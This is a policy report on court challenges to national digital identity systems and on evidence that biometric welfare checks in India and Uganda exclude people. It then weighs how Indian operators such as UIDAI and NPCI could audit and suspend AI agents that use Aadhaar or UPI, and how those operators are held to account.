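Jamaica's 2017 identity law required every citizen and resident to enrol and supply biometrics, and made it a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse. It also required public bodies to demand the new number or card before providing goods or services, even from someone with a valid passport. Julian Robinson, an opposition politician who supported a national identity system in principle, challenged the law before it came into force.

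In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), the Supreme Court of Jamaica ruled in Robinson's favour. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes treated the compulsory collection of biometrics as a search of the person. The government did not show how much data it needed to identify people, so he could not find the amount proportionate. The government also gave no good reason for using the criminal law.

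Sykes compared the Jamaican law with Aadhaar. In India a company sends UIDAI a query and gets an answer, but the Jamaican law gave companies access to the database itself. It did not require them to delete what they found, and the maximum fine for misuse was 500,000 Jamaican dollars, which Sykes thought a company might accept as a cost of doing business. He preferred Chandrachud's view on supervision to the Indian majority's, because no independent body would check whether the identity authority obeyed the law.

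Jamaican judges declared the country's entire mandatory digital identity law void because the rest of it could not stand without the unconstitutional parts, according to Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019). Its replacement, *The National Identification and Registration Act 2021* (Parliament of Jamaica, 2021), made enrolment voluntary.

### Kenya: assess the risks first

Kenya's government wanted a central register, called Huduma Namba, to be the "single source of truth" for checking identity and providing services, according to Melbourne Law School's *Nubian Rights Forum*. An amendment to the registration law let the government collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the High Court of Kenya found that collecting this data was intrusive, unnecessary and without a proper basis in legislation.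 The court halted the whole system until Kenya had an adequate legal framework, according to Cullen's *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system* (2020).

After the judgment, the government said it had started generating and issuing numbers and cards. Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System* reports fears that the government was not taking the court's order seriously.

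In November 2020 Kenya's government announced the rollout of the Huduma Card. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns to uphold the country's constitution, challenged it in court because the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. Kenya's 2019 data protection law requires this written study of the risks and the measures to reduce them before any high-risk use of personal data. The government had collected the data before the law existed. In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), the High Court of Kenya applied the law anyway, because the constitutional right to privacy predated both the law and the data collection. Justice Jairus Ngaah said the state had "put the cart before the horse", quashed the rollout and ordered an assessment. The Court of Appeal refused to suspend his orders, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

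The next government replaced Huduma Namba with a similar system, Maisha Namba. In December 2023 the High Court halted that too for lack of an impact assessment (Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba for lack*). In February 2024 a judge let card printing resume, which allowed officials to work through a backlog of 600,000 applications (Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*).

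Another judge paused the system in July 2024, reasoning that the damage would be hard to undo if the court later found the system unconstitutional (Biometric Update, *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*). The pause ended in August, and by July 2026 the government had issued 1.7 million cards (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*). Kenya's judges have repeatedly delayed digital identity and made the government take data protection more seriously, but they have not stopped it.

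### Mauritius: fingerprints on a card

A 2013 law in Mauritius required adult citizens to get an identity card with their fingerprints on a chip. Maharajah Madhewoo refused to get one. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the government could take fingerprints but could not keep them in a central database. The judges wrote that they were alarmed by how easily others could obtain the data without a court order, and the Supreme Court of Jamaica later quoted that passage. The government destroyed the database but kept the fingerprints on the cards. In 2016 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Mauritius, upheld that arrangement.

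Madhewoo then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. In 2021, in *M.M. v. Mauritius*, the Committee found that storing his fingerprints on a card would arbitrarily interfere with his privacy. Mauritius had not given enough information about how it would protect the data if, for example, someone stole or copied the card. The Committee asked Mauritius to review the practice but cannot strike down a law.

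### Compulsion, evidence and timing

Jamaica and Mauritius threatened to prosecute people who did not comply, whereas India made people enrol in Aadhaar or lose their benefits or the use of their bank accounts. A majority of India's Supreme Court accepted this requirement for welfare, where the state was giving something, but not for bank accounts, where people could lose access to their own money.

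Governments also lost when they could not justify the details of their systems. UIDAI gave the Indian court evidence that it collected the minimum data. Jamaica gave its court no such evidence, and Mauritius could not satisfy the Committee that its system was secure.

The remedy depended partly on how widely an identity scheme was already in use. Jamaica's judges could void a law that nobody had yet used. India had enrolled most of its population by 2018, and the majority of the court refused to cancel even the enrolments that predated the Aadhaar Act, partly because people would have had to enrol again. Courts can be tougher on private companies. In 2025 a Kenyan judge ordered Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human, to delete all the biometric data it had collected in Kenya within seven days, according to the law firm Michalsons.

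### The company's interest and Meera's privacy

Suppose India announces that no AI service may use Aadhaar until an approved laboratory has audited its safety. The start-up in Pune, which uses the Aadhaar app to check that Meera is an adult, has to stop doing so until it passes the audit.

The start-up has lost access to a useful service, but nobody has invaded its privacy, so it would have to argue that the rule treats it unequally or unreasonably restricts its freedom to do business. Such an argument succeeded in 2020, when the Supreme Court struck down an RBI circular that stopped banks from serving cryptocurrency businesses. The Court accepted that the RBI had the power to act, but found the ban disproportionate because the RBI had not shown that any bank had been harmed. UIDAI would therefore be wise to collect evidence of harm by AI services before it restricts them. A foreign developer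 would have to rely mainly on the right to equality, because only citizens have the freedom to do business.

The rule affects Meera's privacy only if it exposes her data or forces her to identify herself. For example, an auditor might read her conversations with the assistant, or the start-up might respond to losing the app by asking for a copy of her Aadhaar card. The Puttaswamy test applies to these effects.

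### The audit rule under the Puttaswamy test

UIDAI could probably require an audit of how an AI service protects identity data, since section 4(4) already covers privacy and security. If it used a circular to require tests for harmful advice, a court might strike down the requirement, as happened with the phone rule. An Act of Parliament requiring the tests would avoid this problem.

Protecting people from unsafe AI services would easily qualify as a legitimate aim, but the government would have to keep to it. Sykes was suspicious of the Jamaican law partly because one of its stated purposes was to gather statistics on people's "social, economic and general activities". An audit rule that also let officials record who used which chatbot would raise the same suspicion.

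An audit requirement passes the suitability part of the proportionality test if it catches a reasonable share of unsafe services. Necessity is harder to show, because Parliament could instead require audits of all risky AI services, whether or not they use Aadhaar. That would protect more people but restrict companies more, since a company that failed could not sell its product at all. A better objection is that the rule is too broad. A hotel's booking assistant that only checks a guest's name does not need the same audit as one that spends money, so the government should limit the rule to services that could do serious harm.

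The laboratory should use invented customers wherever possible, so it doesn't need Meera's data. A company that fails should get written reasons and a chance to appeal. If investigators need records older than six months, the start-up can keep logs of the assistant's actions without storing Aadhaar details.

The majority of the Indian court upheld Aadhaar partly because UIDAI does not know why each check takes place. Parliament could let UIDAI record the purpose so that it could spot AI services that misuse Aadhaar, but this would remove one of the grounds for the ruling.

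### A condition on the service or compulsion on the person

Small changes to the rule could shift the burden from the company to the customer:

| Rule | Effect on Meera | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| AI services must pass an audit before using Aadhaar, and must offer another way to prove identity | She may lose one convenient check | Good, with an Act behind the rule |
| Everyone who uses a chatbot must verify with Aadhaar | She must use Aadhaar or go without | Doubtful even with an Act, because less intrusive age checks exist |
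| Auditors may read real conversations alongside customers' Aadhaar details | Strangers learn what she told the assistant | Poor, unless tests with invented customers would not work |
| A ministry's AI system must pass an audit before it uses Aadhaar to assess welfare claims | Her benefit may be late if the system fails | Good only if officials process claims by hand in the meantime |

Supporters of the audit rule can argue that it follows from the 2018 judgment and that Meera's right to privacy is a reason to have it. The court feared that companies would exploit people's identity data, and an audit would keep out some of the companies most likely to do so. Supporters can also argue that Meera would give up nothing, because she could still prove her age in another way.

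Opponents can reply that an audit would make private use of Aadhaar look safe and so encourage more of it. If most AI services adopted Aadhaar, Meera might hardly be able to use one without it, even though no law required it. The majority of judges in the Indian case recognised a similar effect in welfare, where a voluntary number became compulsory in practice.

The supporters have the better argument as long as customers have a real alternative. The law already requires companies that authenticate customers against the central database to offer an alternative, but that alternative could take a week and involve posting documents. Parliament could require AI services to offer one that is about as quick and cheap as Aadhaar.

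## Who loses out when a check fails?

When an identity check fails, the people who lose most are usually those least able to absorb the loss, including the very poor, the elderly, and labourers whose fingerprints have worn away. Economists documented this in detail in a randomised study of India's fingerprint checks for subsidised food. An AI access condition would test services rather than people, so it would not repeat those failures exactly. But suspending a service also cuts off its users, some of whom would struggle without it.

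### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. Some of the grain has always gone missing on the way. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began giving shop dealers machines that check each customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar before a sale.

*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) describes a test of the machines that the researchers ran with the state. A lottery decided which of 132 areas in ten districts would get the machines first. The researchers then surveyed more than 14,000 households, matched them to their ration cards, and compared areas that had the machines with those still waiting.

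The machines did not reduce theft. In both groups of areas, about 20 per cent of the value of people's rations never reached them. A fingerprint proves a customer's identity, but not how much rice she receives. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi explain in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that dealers often kept back part of a real customer's ration. Fake ration cards, which the check might have caught, made up at most 3 per cent of the total.

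The check made it harder to collect food, and customers made more wasted trips to the shop. The average household received as much as before, but households that had not linked their ration card to an Aadhaar number lost about 10 per cent of their benefits. About 23 per cent of beneficiaries had unlinked cards when the state introduced the machines, and those cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste households.

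### The state cuts the dealers' supplies

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer, a policy called reconciliation. If the records showed that a dealer had handed out only 70 of his 100 kilograms, the state would send him 70 the next month.

This policy reduced theft for a while. In the first month, the value of the rice and wheat that the state sent to dealers fell by 31 per cent. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of the reduction was grain that would otherwise have gone missing, and the other 30 per cent was food that legitimate customers lost. The share of households that received no rice or wheat rose by ten percentage points. These estimates are less certain than those for the fingerprint check, because reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the researchers had to rely mainly on comparing the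 months before and after.

Customers lost food partly because the state counted grain left over from as much as ten months earlier. Many dealers no longer had that grain, so they had little to hand out when the state told them to use up their stocks. Jharkhand withdrew the policy within four months, after complaints from dealers and customers, but brought reconciliation back in August 2018. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

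The two groups of economists agree that the check alone caused "pain without gain", as Drèze and colleagues put it, but disagree about reconciliation. Drèze and colleagues calculate that customers bore 49 per cent of the cut over the full four months, and they see the fall in theft as a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had already taken. Muralidharan and colleagues think that if the state had ignored the old stocks, it could still have reduced theft, though by less, without taking food from customers. That is plausible, but they projected it from their data and did not test it directly.

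### Old couples, widows and cancelled cards

In June 2017 Drèze and colleagues ran a smaller survey of 890 households in 32 Jharkhand villages, which gives a clearer picture of who had trouble. In 7 per cent of households, mainly elderly couples or widows living alone, nobody had an Aadhaar number. People made an average of 1.5 trips a month to collect their food in villages where shops used online checks, compared with 1.1 in villages with offline shops. Muralidharan and colleagues note that Drèze and colleagues did not report whether that difference could be due to chance.

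Even people with a linked number could fail the check, because the connection, the server and the fingerprint scan all had to work at the same time. Drèze (2017), in *Aadhaar or else*, put the failure rate in Jharkhand at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, with elderly people and manual labourers often among those affected. The failures also gave dealers a new opportunity to steal, because the rations of customers who could not pass the check stayed in the shop.

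Some families lost their ration cards altogether. In March 2017 Jharkhand's most senior civil servant ordered the cancellation of cards not linked to Aadhaar. The state called these cards fake, but later visits in three areas found that most of the cardholders were alive and eligible.

One cancelled ration card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, who was 11. According to the government's answer in the Rajya Sabha (2017), officials deleted the card on 22 July, and the ration shop received her mother's Aadhaar card in August. Santoshi died on 28 September. Drèze and colleagues say she died after prolonged hunger, while the state government blamed disease. A local official later ordered an allowance for the family.

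### Why 92 per cent of people were satisfied

National surveys report much better results. *State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues, 2019) surveyed more than 167,000 people and found that 92 per cent were satisfied with Aadhaar. Only 0.8 per cent had lost a welfare service because of a problem with Aadhaar, and several times as many had lost one for other reasons. Among people who collected rations, 5 per cent had failed the fingerprint check on their last visit, and about a third of those went home without food. Omidyar Network India, which invests in digital identity, funded the survey, but the researchers published their data so that others could check it.

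Satisfaction is a weak guide to harm here. Of the people shut out of a service because of Aadhaar, 67 per cent still said they were satisfied. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that people are used to struggling to get what the government owes them. Many also approve of measures against fraud even when these inconvenience them.

A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers. The check fails for 0.5 per cent of 900 of them, and for 15 per cent of the other 100, who are elderly or do manual work. The shop's overall failure rate is only about 2 per cent, but about three-quarters of the failures fall on those 100 people.

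It also matters whether the same people fail every time, which a monthly failure rate does not show. If the check failed for a random 2 per cent of customers each month, about a fifth of all customers would miss a ration at least once in a year, and few would miss several. If it failed for the same 2 per cent every month, those customers would get no rations all year. Labourers' fingerprints stay worn from one month to the next, so the second pattern is probably closer to the truth for them.

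The survey found that only 5 per cent of adults had no Aadhaar number, but 30 per cent of homeless people and 27 per cent of third-gender people had none. Among people without a number, 15 per cent had been excluded from at least one service for reasons related to Aadhaar, compared with 2.5 per cent of everyone surveyed. Muralidharan and colleagues note that even 2 per cent of India's population is more than 20 million people.

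Researchers also mean different things by "exclusion". The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that it can mean inconvenience, a delay or the complete loss of a benefit, and that the cause may have nothing to do with digital systems.

UIDAI has said that the problem is small and that others are responsible for it. In a statement published by Omidyar Network, its then chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, blamed local administration for exclusion from rations and said that the law provides other ways to identify people who cannot authenticate. *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude*, an essay in Ideas for India, reports that UIDAI also says it only supplies a platform and that ministries are responsible for how they use it. The essay argues that UIDAI's denials would be more convincing if the agency published data on wrongful exclusion.

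The law allowed alternatives, as Pandey said, but many people could not use them. Among those whose fingerprints failed when they tried to collect rations or a pension, about two-thirds had no other working way to authenticate.

### Uganda's identity card

In Uganda the main problem was getting an identity card at all. The country's national identity system, Ndaga Muntu, began in 2014 as a security project. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues, 2021) estimates from official figures that 23 to 33 per cent of adults had not received a card. Since 2019, public health centres have nonetheless required patients to show one. The researchers were at a health centre in Kayunga when a pregnant woman arrived bleeding, and staff told her they would not treat her without her card.

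The card also controls access to a pension for people over 80. Okye, who is 88 and blind, does not qualify because his card understates his age by nine years. Replacing or correcting a card costs at least 50,000 shillings, about $14, in a country where more than 40 per cent of people live on less than $1.90 a day. Preliminary government data suggested that at least 50,000 of the roughly 200,000 Ugandans over 80 had errors on their cards or had been unable to register.

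Cioffi and colleagues interviewed more than 450 people, including health workers and officials, but did not choose them at random, so the interviews show how people lose care and pensions but not how often. The government disputes that the requirement excludes older people. In a court case that campaigners brought in 2022, the Attorney General said there was no evidence that it did, according to Biometric Update's *Ugandan digital ID on trial*.

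Global Press Journal reports that Ugandans used to be able to prove who they were with voter cards, driving permits or even baptismal cards. Few of these were as secure as a biometric card, but a person who lacked one document could show another. When a single card is compulsory, any error in the register could leave someone without health care.

### Telangana's welfare software

In Telangana, a state in southern India, officials used software called Samagra Vedika to decide who was too well off for subsidised food. It combines records from many government databases and links those that appear to belong to the same person, using details such as names and addresses, which many people share.

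In January 2024 Al Jazeera published an investigation by the Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, into the consequences of the software's errors. Bismillah Bee, a widow, lost her subsidised food because the system recorded her late husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner, apparently confusing him with someone who had a similar name. The journalists reported that Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards without notice between 2014 and 2019. After the Supreme Court ordered a fresh check in 2022, officials found that at least 7.5 per cent of the cancellations they had reviewed by then were wrongful.

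Nobody doubted who Bee was, and she could have passed any fingerprint check. The error was in a record she had never seen, and she had to prove that her family did not own a car. If a payment system refuses a customer's AI agent, the customer could be in a similar position. She would know that the payment had failed, but the reason might be a risk score or a test result that only the operator can see.

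### From failed fingerprints to suspended agents

An AI access condition should do less harm than a ration check, for two reasons. The laboratory tests the agent once for all its users, so nobody fails because of their age or job. And a person whose agent stops working can usually pay a bill another way, whereas a family that depends on subsidised food may have only one ration shop within reach.

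Even a very accurate check would wrongly refuse many payments on a system as large as UPI. Suppose AI agents had made 1 per cent of UPI's 24.51 billion payments in August 2026, or about 245 million. If the checks had wrongly refused 0.5 per cent of those, about 1.2 million payments would have failed that month.

How much these failures matter depends on who bears them. If they were spread evenly over 20 million users, each person would have a failed payment about once every 16 months, and most would just pay by hand. If the same failures fell on 100,000 people, each would have about 12 a month. A fraud check flags unusual behaviour, so it might repeatedly stop people who use their agents in unusual ways, including some with disabilities.

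Suspending a service affects all its users on the same day. Suppose Anil, who is blind, has an agent that reads his bills aloud and pays them. NPCI suspends the agent because it has been paying forged bills for other customers. A sighted user can open her payment app and pay her bills there, but Anil may find the app hard to use and have to give his PIN to a neighbour, which exposes him to a different kind of theft.

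Someone who speaks only Santali, a language of eastern India, could have a similar problem if she uses an agent to deal with a bank that writes to her in English. After a suspension, the agent could still translate for her, because translation does not need a rail. But it could no longer fetch her records or send money, and she might have to pay a middleman to do these things. When poor people had to link their ration cards to Aadhaar, middlemen charged them at every step, according to Drèze.

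Agents on UPI are too new for anyone to know how many people will depend on them and have difficulty switching. An operator could ask companies, at registration, whether they serve such people, and plan for those users before it suspends an agent.

### Small developers and their customers

An audit costs roughly the same however many users a product has. If it costs 2 million rupees a year, a company with 2 million customers pays one rupee per customer, while a start-up with 500 customers pays 4,000. The start-up will probably close or never apply. Australia had to create cheaper routes into its data-sharing system partly for this reason.

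The start-up's customers may lose more than its founders do. Large companies will build agents for Hindi and English speakers because those languages have so many speakers. An agent for Santali speakers, or for people who are deaf and blind, is more likely to come from a small company or a charity. A flat audit fee would therefore tend to remove the products whose users have the fewest alternatives.

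Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, since their agents can be as error-prone as anyone else's. A low starting cap on spending would be a better compromise too. If each of the 500 customers could spend no more than 2,000 rupees a month through the agent, together they could lose at most 1 million rupees a month, half the price of the audit. NPCI could then put off the full audit until the start-up had more customers or wanted a higher cap. A public laboratory could also test such products free of charge, though taxpayers would pay for it.

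### Alternatives and human override

The best evidence that safeguards can work comes from an earlier randomised study by Muralidharan and colleagues in Andhra Pradesh. Between 2010 and 2012 the state introduced biometric smartcards for pensions and for wages on a public jobs programme. The study covered eight districts with about 20 million rural residents.

Theft from the jobs programme fell by 41 per cent, and workers spent 19 per cent less time collecting their wages. The study found no evidence that people lost benefits. Andhra Pradesh did not make the cards compulsory during the study, and it let officials pay people whose fingerprints did not scan. Some of these people gave a fingerprint on paper instead, or had a trusted local official vouch for them. Among those exposed to the new system, 90 per cent of people in the jobs programme and 93 per cent of pensioners preferred it to the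 old one.

The override may not be the only reason the results differed, because Andhra Pradesh also brought payments closer to people's homes and passed the money it saved by reducing theft on to workers, whereas Jharkhand concentrated on saving public money. But the study shows that a state can allow exceptions and still reduce theft substantially.

Jharkhand also had a fallback, a one-time code sent to the customer's phone, but Totapally and colleagues found that only 39 per cent of Aadhaar holders nationally had linked a correct mobile number. A fallback is of little use if people who fail the first check are likely to lack what it requires. If Anil can't use his agent, a bank employee who can read him a bill over the phone and pay it with his permission would help him much more than another app.

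Overrides create a risk of fraud, because a criminal who has tricked a customer's agent might also persuade the customer to approve the payment. NPCI could limit this risk by allowing overrides only for payees the customer has paid before, such as her electricity company.

### Grace periods and staged penalties

Jharkhand put machines in more than 90 per cent of the study's shops within six months, when only 77 per cent of beneficiaries had linked their cards. The share of beneficiaries with linked cards later passed 98 per cent, so far fewer people would have failed the check if the state had waited. Andhra Pradesh took three to five years to introduce its smartcards and corrected problems along the way. Nobody has tested the effect of speed separately, but the Jharkhand figures are a strong reason to wait until most people are ready.

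A grace period makes sense for an AI company that has missed an audit or needs to update its paperwork, but not for one whose agent is paying forged bills.

Staged penalties suit such cases better. Reconciliation in Jharkhand was meant to pressure dealers, but they passed much of the loss on to their customers. An AI company could do the same, for example by raising its prices to cover a fine. The operator should therefore choose penalties that do not disrupt customers' essential payments, as the RBI did with Mastercard.

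NPCI could first block the agent that pays forged bills from paying anyone the customer has not paid before. This would stop payments on most forged bills, which direct money to a new account, while Anil's agent could still pay his real electricity company. NPCI would suspend the agent completely only if the block failed. This proposal is untested, and NPCI would have to check that fraudsters could not get around the block by, for example, taking over a genuine shop's account.

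### Phoning the users

Fast redress requires the operator to find out quickly that something has gone wrong. In Telangana, Muralidharan and colleagues phoned people who were due to receive a benefit and asked about their experience. Service improved significantly. They recommend that governments make thousands of short calls like this every day.

Calls are useful because official records can mislead. In Jharkhand, the records showed that the state sent out less grain, which officials could present as a saving. Only the household survey showed that some of the grain no longer sent had been people's food. Similarly, NPCI's records would show how many payments it had refused, but not how many of those it should have allowed or what the customers did next.

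Complaints alone don't reliably show who has been harmed. In Andhra Pradesh, officials who could no longer take a share of people's wages exaggerated the system's faults, and the state's leaders nearly scrapped a programme that was working. In Jharkhand, activists correctly reported that people were being excluded, but many officials dismissed the reports as ideology. An AI company that has just failed a test will also have reasons to say that its customers are suffering. NPCI could check this by phoning a random sample of those customers within days of a suspension, and could help any who had been left without a way to pay.

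The courts can provide redress, but usually more slowly. A case in Uganda was a partial exception. When the health ministry announced in March 2021 that people would need a national identity card to get a COVID-19 vaccine, two campaign groups sued, and the ministry dropped the rule before the court ruled, according to Unwanted Witness, one of the groups. A customer with an unpaid electricity bill is unlikely to have a campaign group's help, and her supplier may disconnect her long before a judge hears the case. She would be better protected by a rule that suppliers must wait 30 days before disconnecting a customer who missed a payment because an agent was suspended.

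## Who holds the operators of these systems to account?

India's Parliament, its national auditor and its courts can all hold UIDAI to account, but they have often taken years to do so. NPCI answers mainly to the RBI and to the banks that own it, and it says that India's transparency law does not apply to it. A company that either operator refuses has no specialist tribunal to turn to. These gaps would matter more if the operators could also decide which AI services reach most Indians.

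### UIDAI's board and powers

The government created UIDAI by executive order in 2009, and Parliament gave it a statutory basis in 2016. UIDAI, which comes under MeitY, writes most of the rules for companies that use Aadhaar, audits those companies, and decides whether to start a penalty case against them.

UIDAI's board has a part-time chairperson, two part-time members and a full-time chief executive, who is a career civil servant. Its annual report shows that in March 2025 the chairperson was Neelkanth Mishra, the chief economist of Axis Bank. One part-time member ran a fund management company, and the other was a computer science professor who works on AI.

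Mishra's role at UIDAI while employed by Axis Bank brings in outside expertise but can also create conflicts of interest. UIDAI penalised Axis Bank before Mishra joined, and the bank later became a partner in the ChatGPT payments pilot. There is no evidence that Mishra has favoured his employer. But if UIDAI began judging AI services, he would need to stay out of decisions about the bank's partners.

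UIDAI also earns fees from organisations that check identities, so it loses potential income whenever it refuses one. A parliamentary committee has asked it to publish reports on how it uses its funds. According to ThePrint, the ministry has not disclosed how much of UIDAI's spending is funded by fees and how much by government grants.

Citizens can request records from UIDAI under the Right to Information Act. A company can appeal a penalty to the telecoms tribunal, but a company that is refused registration can only ask UIDAI to reconsider or ask a high court to review the decision, which is slower.

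### Who controls NPCI?

Ten banks founded NPCI, and Retail Banker International's list shows that six of them were state-owned. Other banks and payment companies have since bought shares, including 19 firms that took a combined 4.63 per cent, as Electronic Payments International reported. Some companies that must follow NPCI's rules therefore own a small part of it. State-owned banks held 57 per cent in 2019, according to The Quint's *NPCI A Public Body?*.

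The RBI authorises NPCI to run payment systems under a 2007 statute and can give it orders. The two institutions are close, and NPCI's chairman, Ajay Kumar Choudhary, spent more than thirty years at the RBI, according to Fernandes (2024) in *NPCI appoints Ajay Kumar Choudhary as non-executive chairman of board*.

The government gained a formal say in 2025, when a new Payments Regulatory Board took over supervising payment systems. Three of its six members are central government nominees, whereas the previous board had none, according to Telangana Today's *Six-member board to regulate payment systems in India* (2025). A Reserve Bank of India press release lists MeitY's top civil servant among the members. MeitY is also responsible for UIDAI and is preparing the AI law. This could help the two operators apply the same AI standard, but it also gives one ministry influence over both.

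In 2019 the Central Information Commission, which decides disputes under the Right to Information Act, ruled that the Act did not cover NPCI. It reasoned that the government held no shares in NPCI, appointed none of its directors and did not control its daily work. Prashant Reddy and Yogesh Byadwal call the ruling poorly reasoned in *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* (The India Forum, 2026). They argue that NPCI is a government company because state-owned banks hold most of its shares. They add that the government allocated 87.3 billion rupees between 2021 and 2025 to support payments by UPI and RuPay.

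A recent case may help their argument. According to an article in Chartered Secretary (2026), the Delhi High Court has ruled that the Act covers the National Stock Exchange, which, like NPCI, is a company that regulates those who use its system. The ruling does not settle whether the Act covers NPCI.

An AI company would have more reason to worry about NPCI's claim, made to the Madras High Court, that it is not part of the "state" in the constitutional sense. If that is right, NPCI does not have to respect fundamental rights, and high courts cannot review its decisions as they would a public body's. The start-up in Pune could not then challenge NPCI's refusal as arbitrary, and would have to rely on its contracts, competition law or a complaint to the RBI.

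### What the national auditor found

The auditor's report on UIDAI reached Parliament in April 2022 and covered the five years to March 2019. Besides the missed yearly audits, CAG found that UIDAI had let companies start using Aadhaar without first verifying their infrastructure and technical support, although its own regulations required it to.

UIDAI also relied on companies' own assurances after admitting them. From July 2017 it required them to store Aadhaar numbers in separate, secure databases, but it did not independently verify that they did. In the year before it blocked unregistered fingerprint scanners, it answered about 3.85 billion e-KYC requests. CAG found no assurance that the companies' software had not stored people's biometrics.

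The auditor also criticised the identity numbers themselves. By November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicates. Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, points out that the claimed 99.9 per cent accuracy in detecting duplicates is UIDAI's own figure, and that no outside body has had access to the live database to test it.

UIDAI accepted the auditor's recommendations in October 2020. It said the share of companies submitting audits had already risen from about 35 to 52 per cent, and it has since introduced an AI-based system for detecting duplicates. But a parliamentary panel was still questioning officials about the report in July 2025, more than six years after the period it covered. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an audit this slow would usually describe products that no longer exist.

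### Data leaks and UIDAI's replies

In 2017 the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, reported that four government websites had exposed as many as 135 million Aadhaar numbers. UIDAI replied that someone must have hacked one of the sites, and asked the researchers to identify those involved.

The following January, a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees for a login that let her look up the name, address and photograph behind any Aadhaar number. UIDAI denied a breach, saying nobody had accessed the biometric data, and filed a police complaint that named the reporter. Within days it also announced a useful reform, a temporary number that people could give to companies instead of their Aadhaar number.

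In October 2023 a security company found someone offering to sell the personal details of 815 million Indians, including Aadhaar numbers. The suspected source was a medical research body's records.

MPs raised reports of leaked Aadhaar data at the July 2025 hearing. According to unnamed sources cited by Deccan Herald, officials said that nobody could breach the central database and that the leaks came from enrolment centres or elsewhere, sometimes from spreadsheets. The panel asked UIDAI for a scientific examination of the database.

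UIDAI's defence is partly fair. It says in its annual report that there has been no reported leak of fingerprints or iris scans from its servers. But a person whose address and Aadhaar number are for sale is no safer if the data came from somewhere else. If the weak points are the organisations connected to the database, UIDAI has a stronger reason to inspect them before admitting them.

When a leak or a faulty AI agent affects several systems, it is unclear who is responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds "no single locus of accountability" for India Stack. An article in Policy Circle, *Digital public infrastructure*, adds that no authority handles incidents across all of it.

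### iSPIRT's volunteers

iSPIRT's volunteers had a part in UPI, Aadhaar's e-KYC service and the account aggregators, according to Inc42's *10 Years Of iSPIRT*. Critics worry about people moving between UIDAI, iSPIRT and companies that use Aadhaar. An op-ed on the website of the Centre for Internet and Society notes that several former members of UIDAI have volunteered for iSPIRT. In 2017 Biometric Update reported that at least three of the 11 backers and directors of AngelPrime, a venture capital fund, had worked with UIDAI. One of them, Balaji Parthasarathy, said that they had no information that was not available to everyone on the Aadhaar website.

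iSPIRT has rules to prevent conflicts of interest. In a draft account of how it works, iSPIRT says that volunteers must declare their conflicts, and that those who leave its policy team for industry must observe a cooling-off period. It has no commercial arrangements with the government and does not recommend companies for licences, but it does accept donations from companies it has worked with. According to *A Deliberative Policy Ecology Approach* (2026), volunteers also commit to not becoming angel investors in companies that might benefit from their policy work.

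These are sensible rules, but iSPIRT enforces them itself. Its reputation suffered in May 2017, when its co-founder Sharad Sharma apologised over anonymous Twitter attacks on Aadhaar's critics. Sharma later helped to write India's AI guidelines. If iSPIRT helped to draft a safety standard for AI agents, the government could publish iSPIRT's advice and the names of its donors, so that outsiders could check for conflicts of interest too.

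### Favouring domestic or established firms

NPCI makes the rules for UPI, but its own app, BHIM, competes with Google Pay and PhonePe. The India Forum reports that the government once set aside 4.95 billion rupees for cashback and referral bonuses on BHIM and did not extend the scheme to rival apps. Business Standard reports that A. P. Hota, NPCI's former chief executive, has argued that NPCI should be allowed to control the payments market so that Indian companies can lead it.

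RuPay has had an advantage too. In 2022 the RBI let people link credit cards to UPI, starting with RuPay cards, and three years later Visa and Mastercard were still waiting to be included. NPCI could similarly write a safety standard that suits agents built on its own protocol and makes agents built on Visa's or Google's harder to certify.

NPCI's defenders can point out that it has repeatedly postponed its market-share cap on Google Pay and PhonePe, which is backed by the American retailer Walmart. The delays are good evidence that NPCI does not simply shut out foreign companies, but weaker evidence that it would treat newcomers fairly, because both apps were already large when it set the cap.

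### From safety to politics

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A government minister said the answer broke Indian law.

In an advisory a week later, MeitY told platforms to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indians, and not to let their AI systems threaten the integrity of elections. Start-ups and investors objected, and two weeks later MeitY dropped the permission requirement.

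The government had a real safety concern, since Google admitted that Gemini was unreliable on political topics. But officials turned a complaint about a political answer into a general demand for permission in about a week, without a vote in Parliament. If they had been able to enforce the demand through UPI, Google would have risked its Indian payments business as well as its chatbot.

Supporters of access conditions can reply that MeitY backed down, and that a narrow standard leaves little room for political misuse. The second point holds for a test that counts how many forged bills an assistant pays, but a test for "harmful" or "unreliable" answers would be much easier to misuse.

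### When safety logs reach the police

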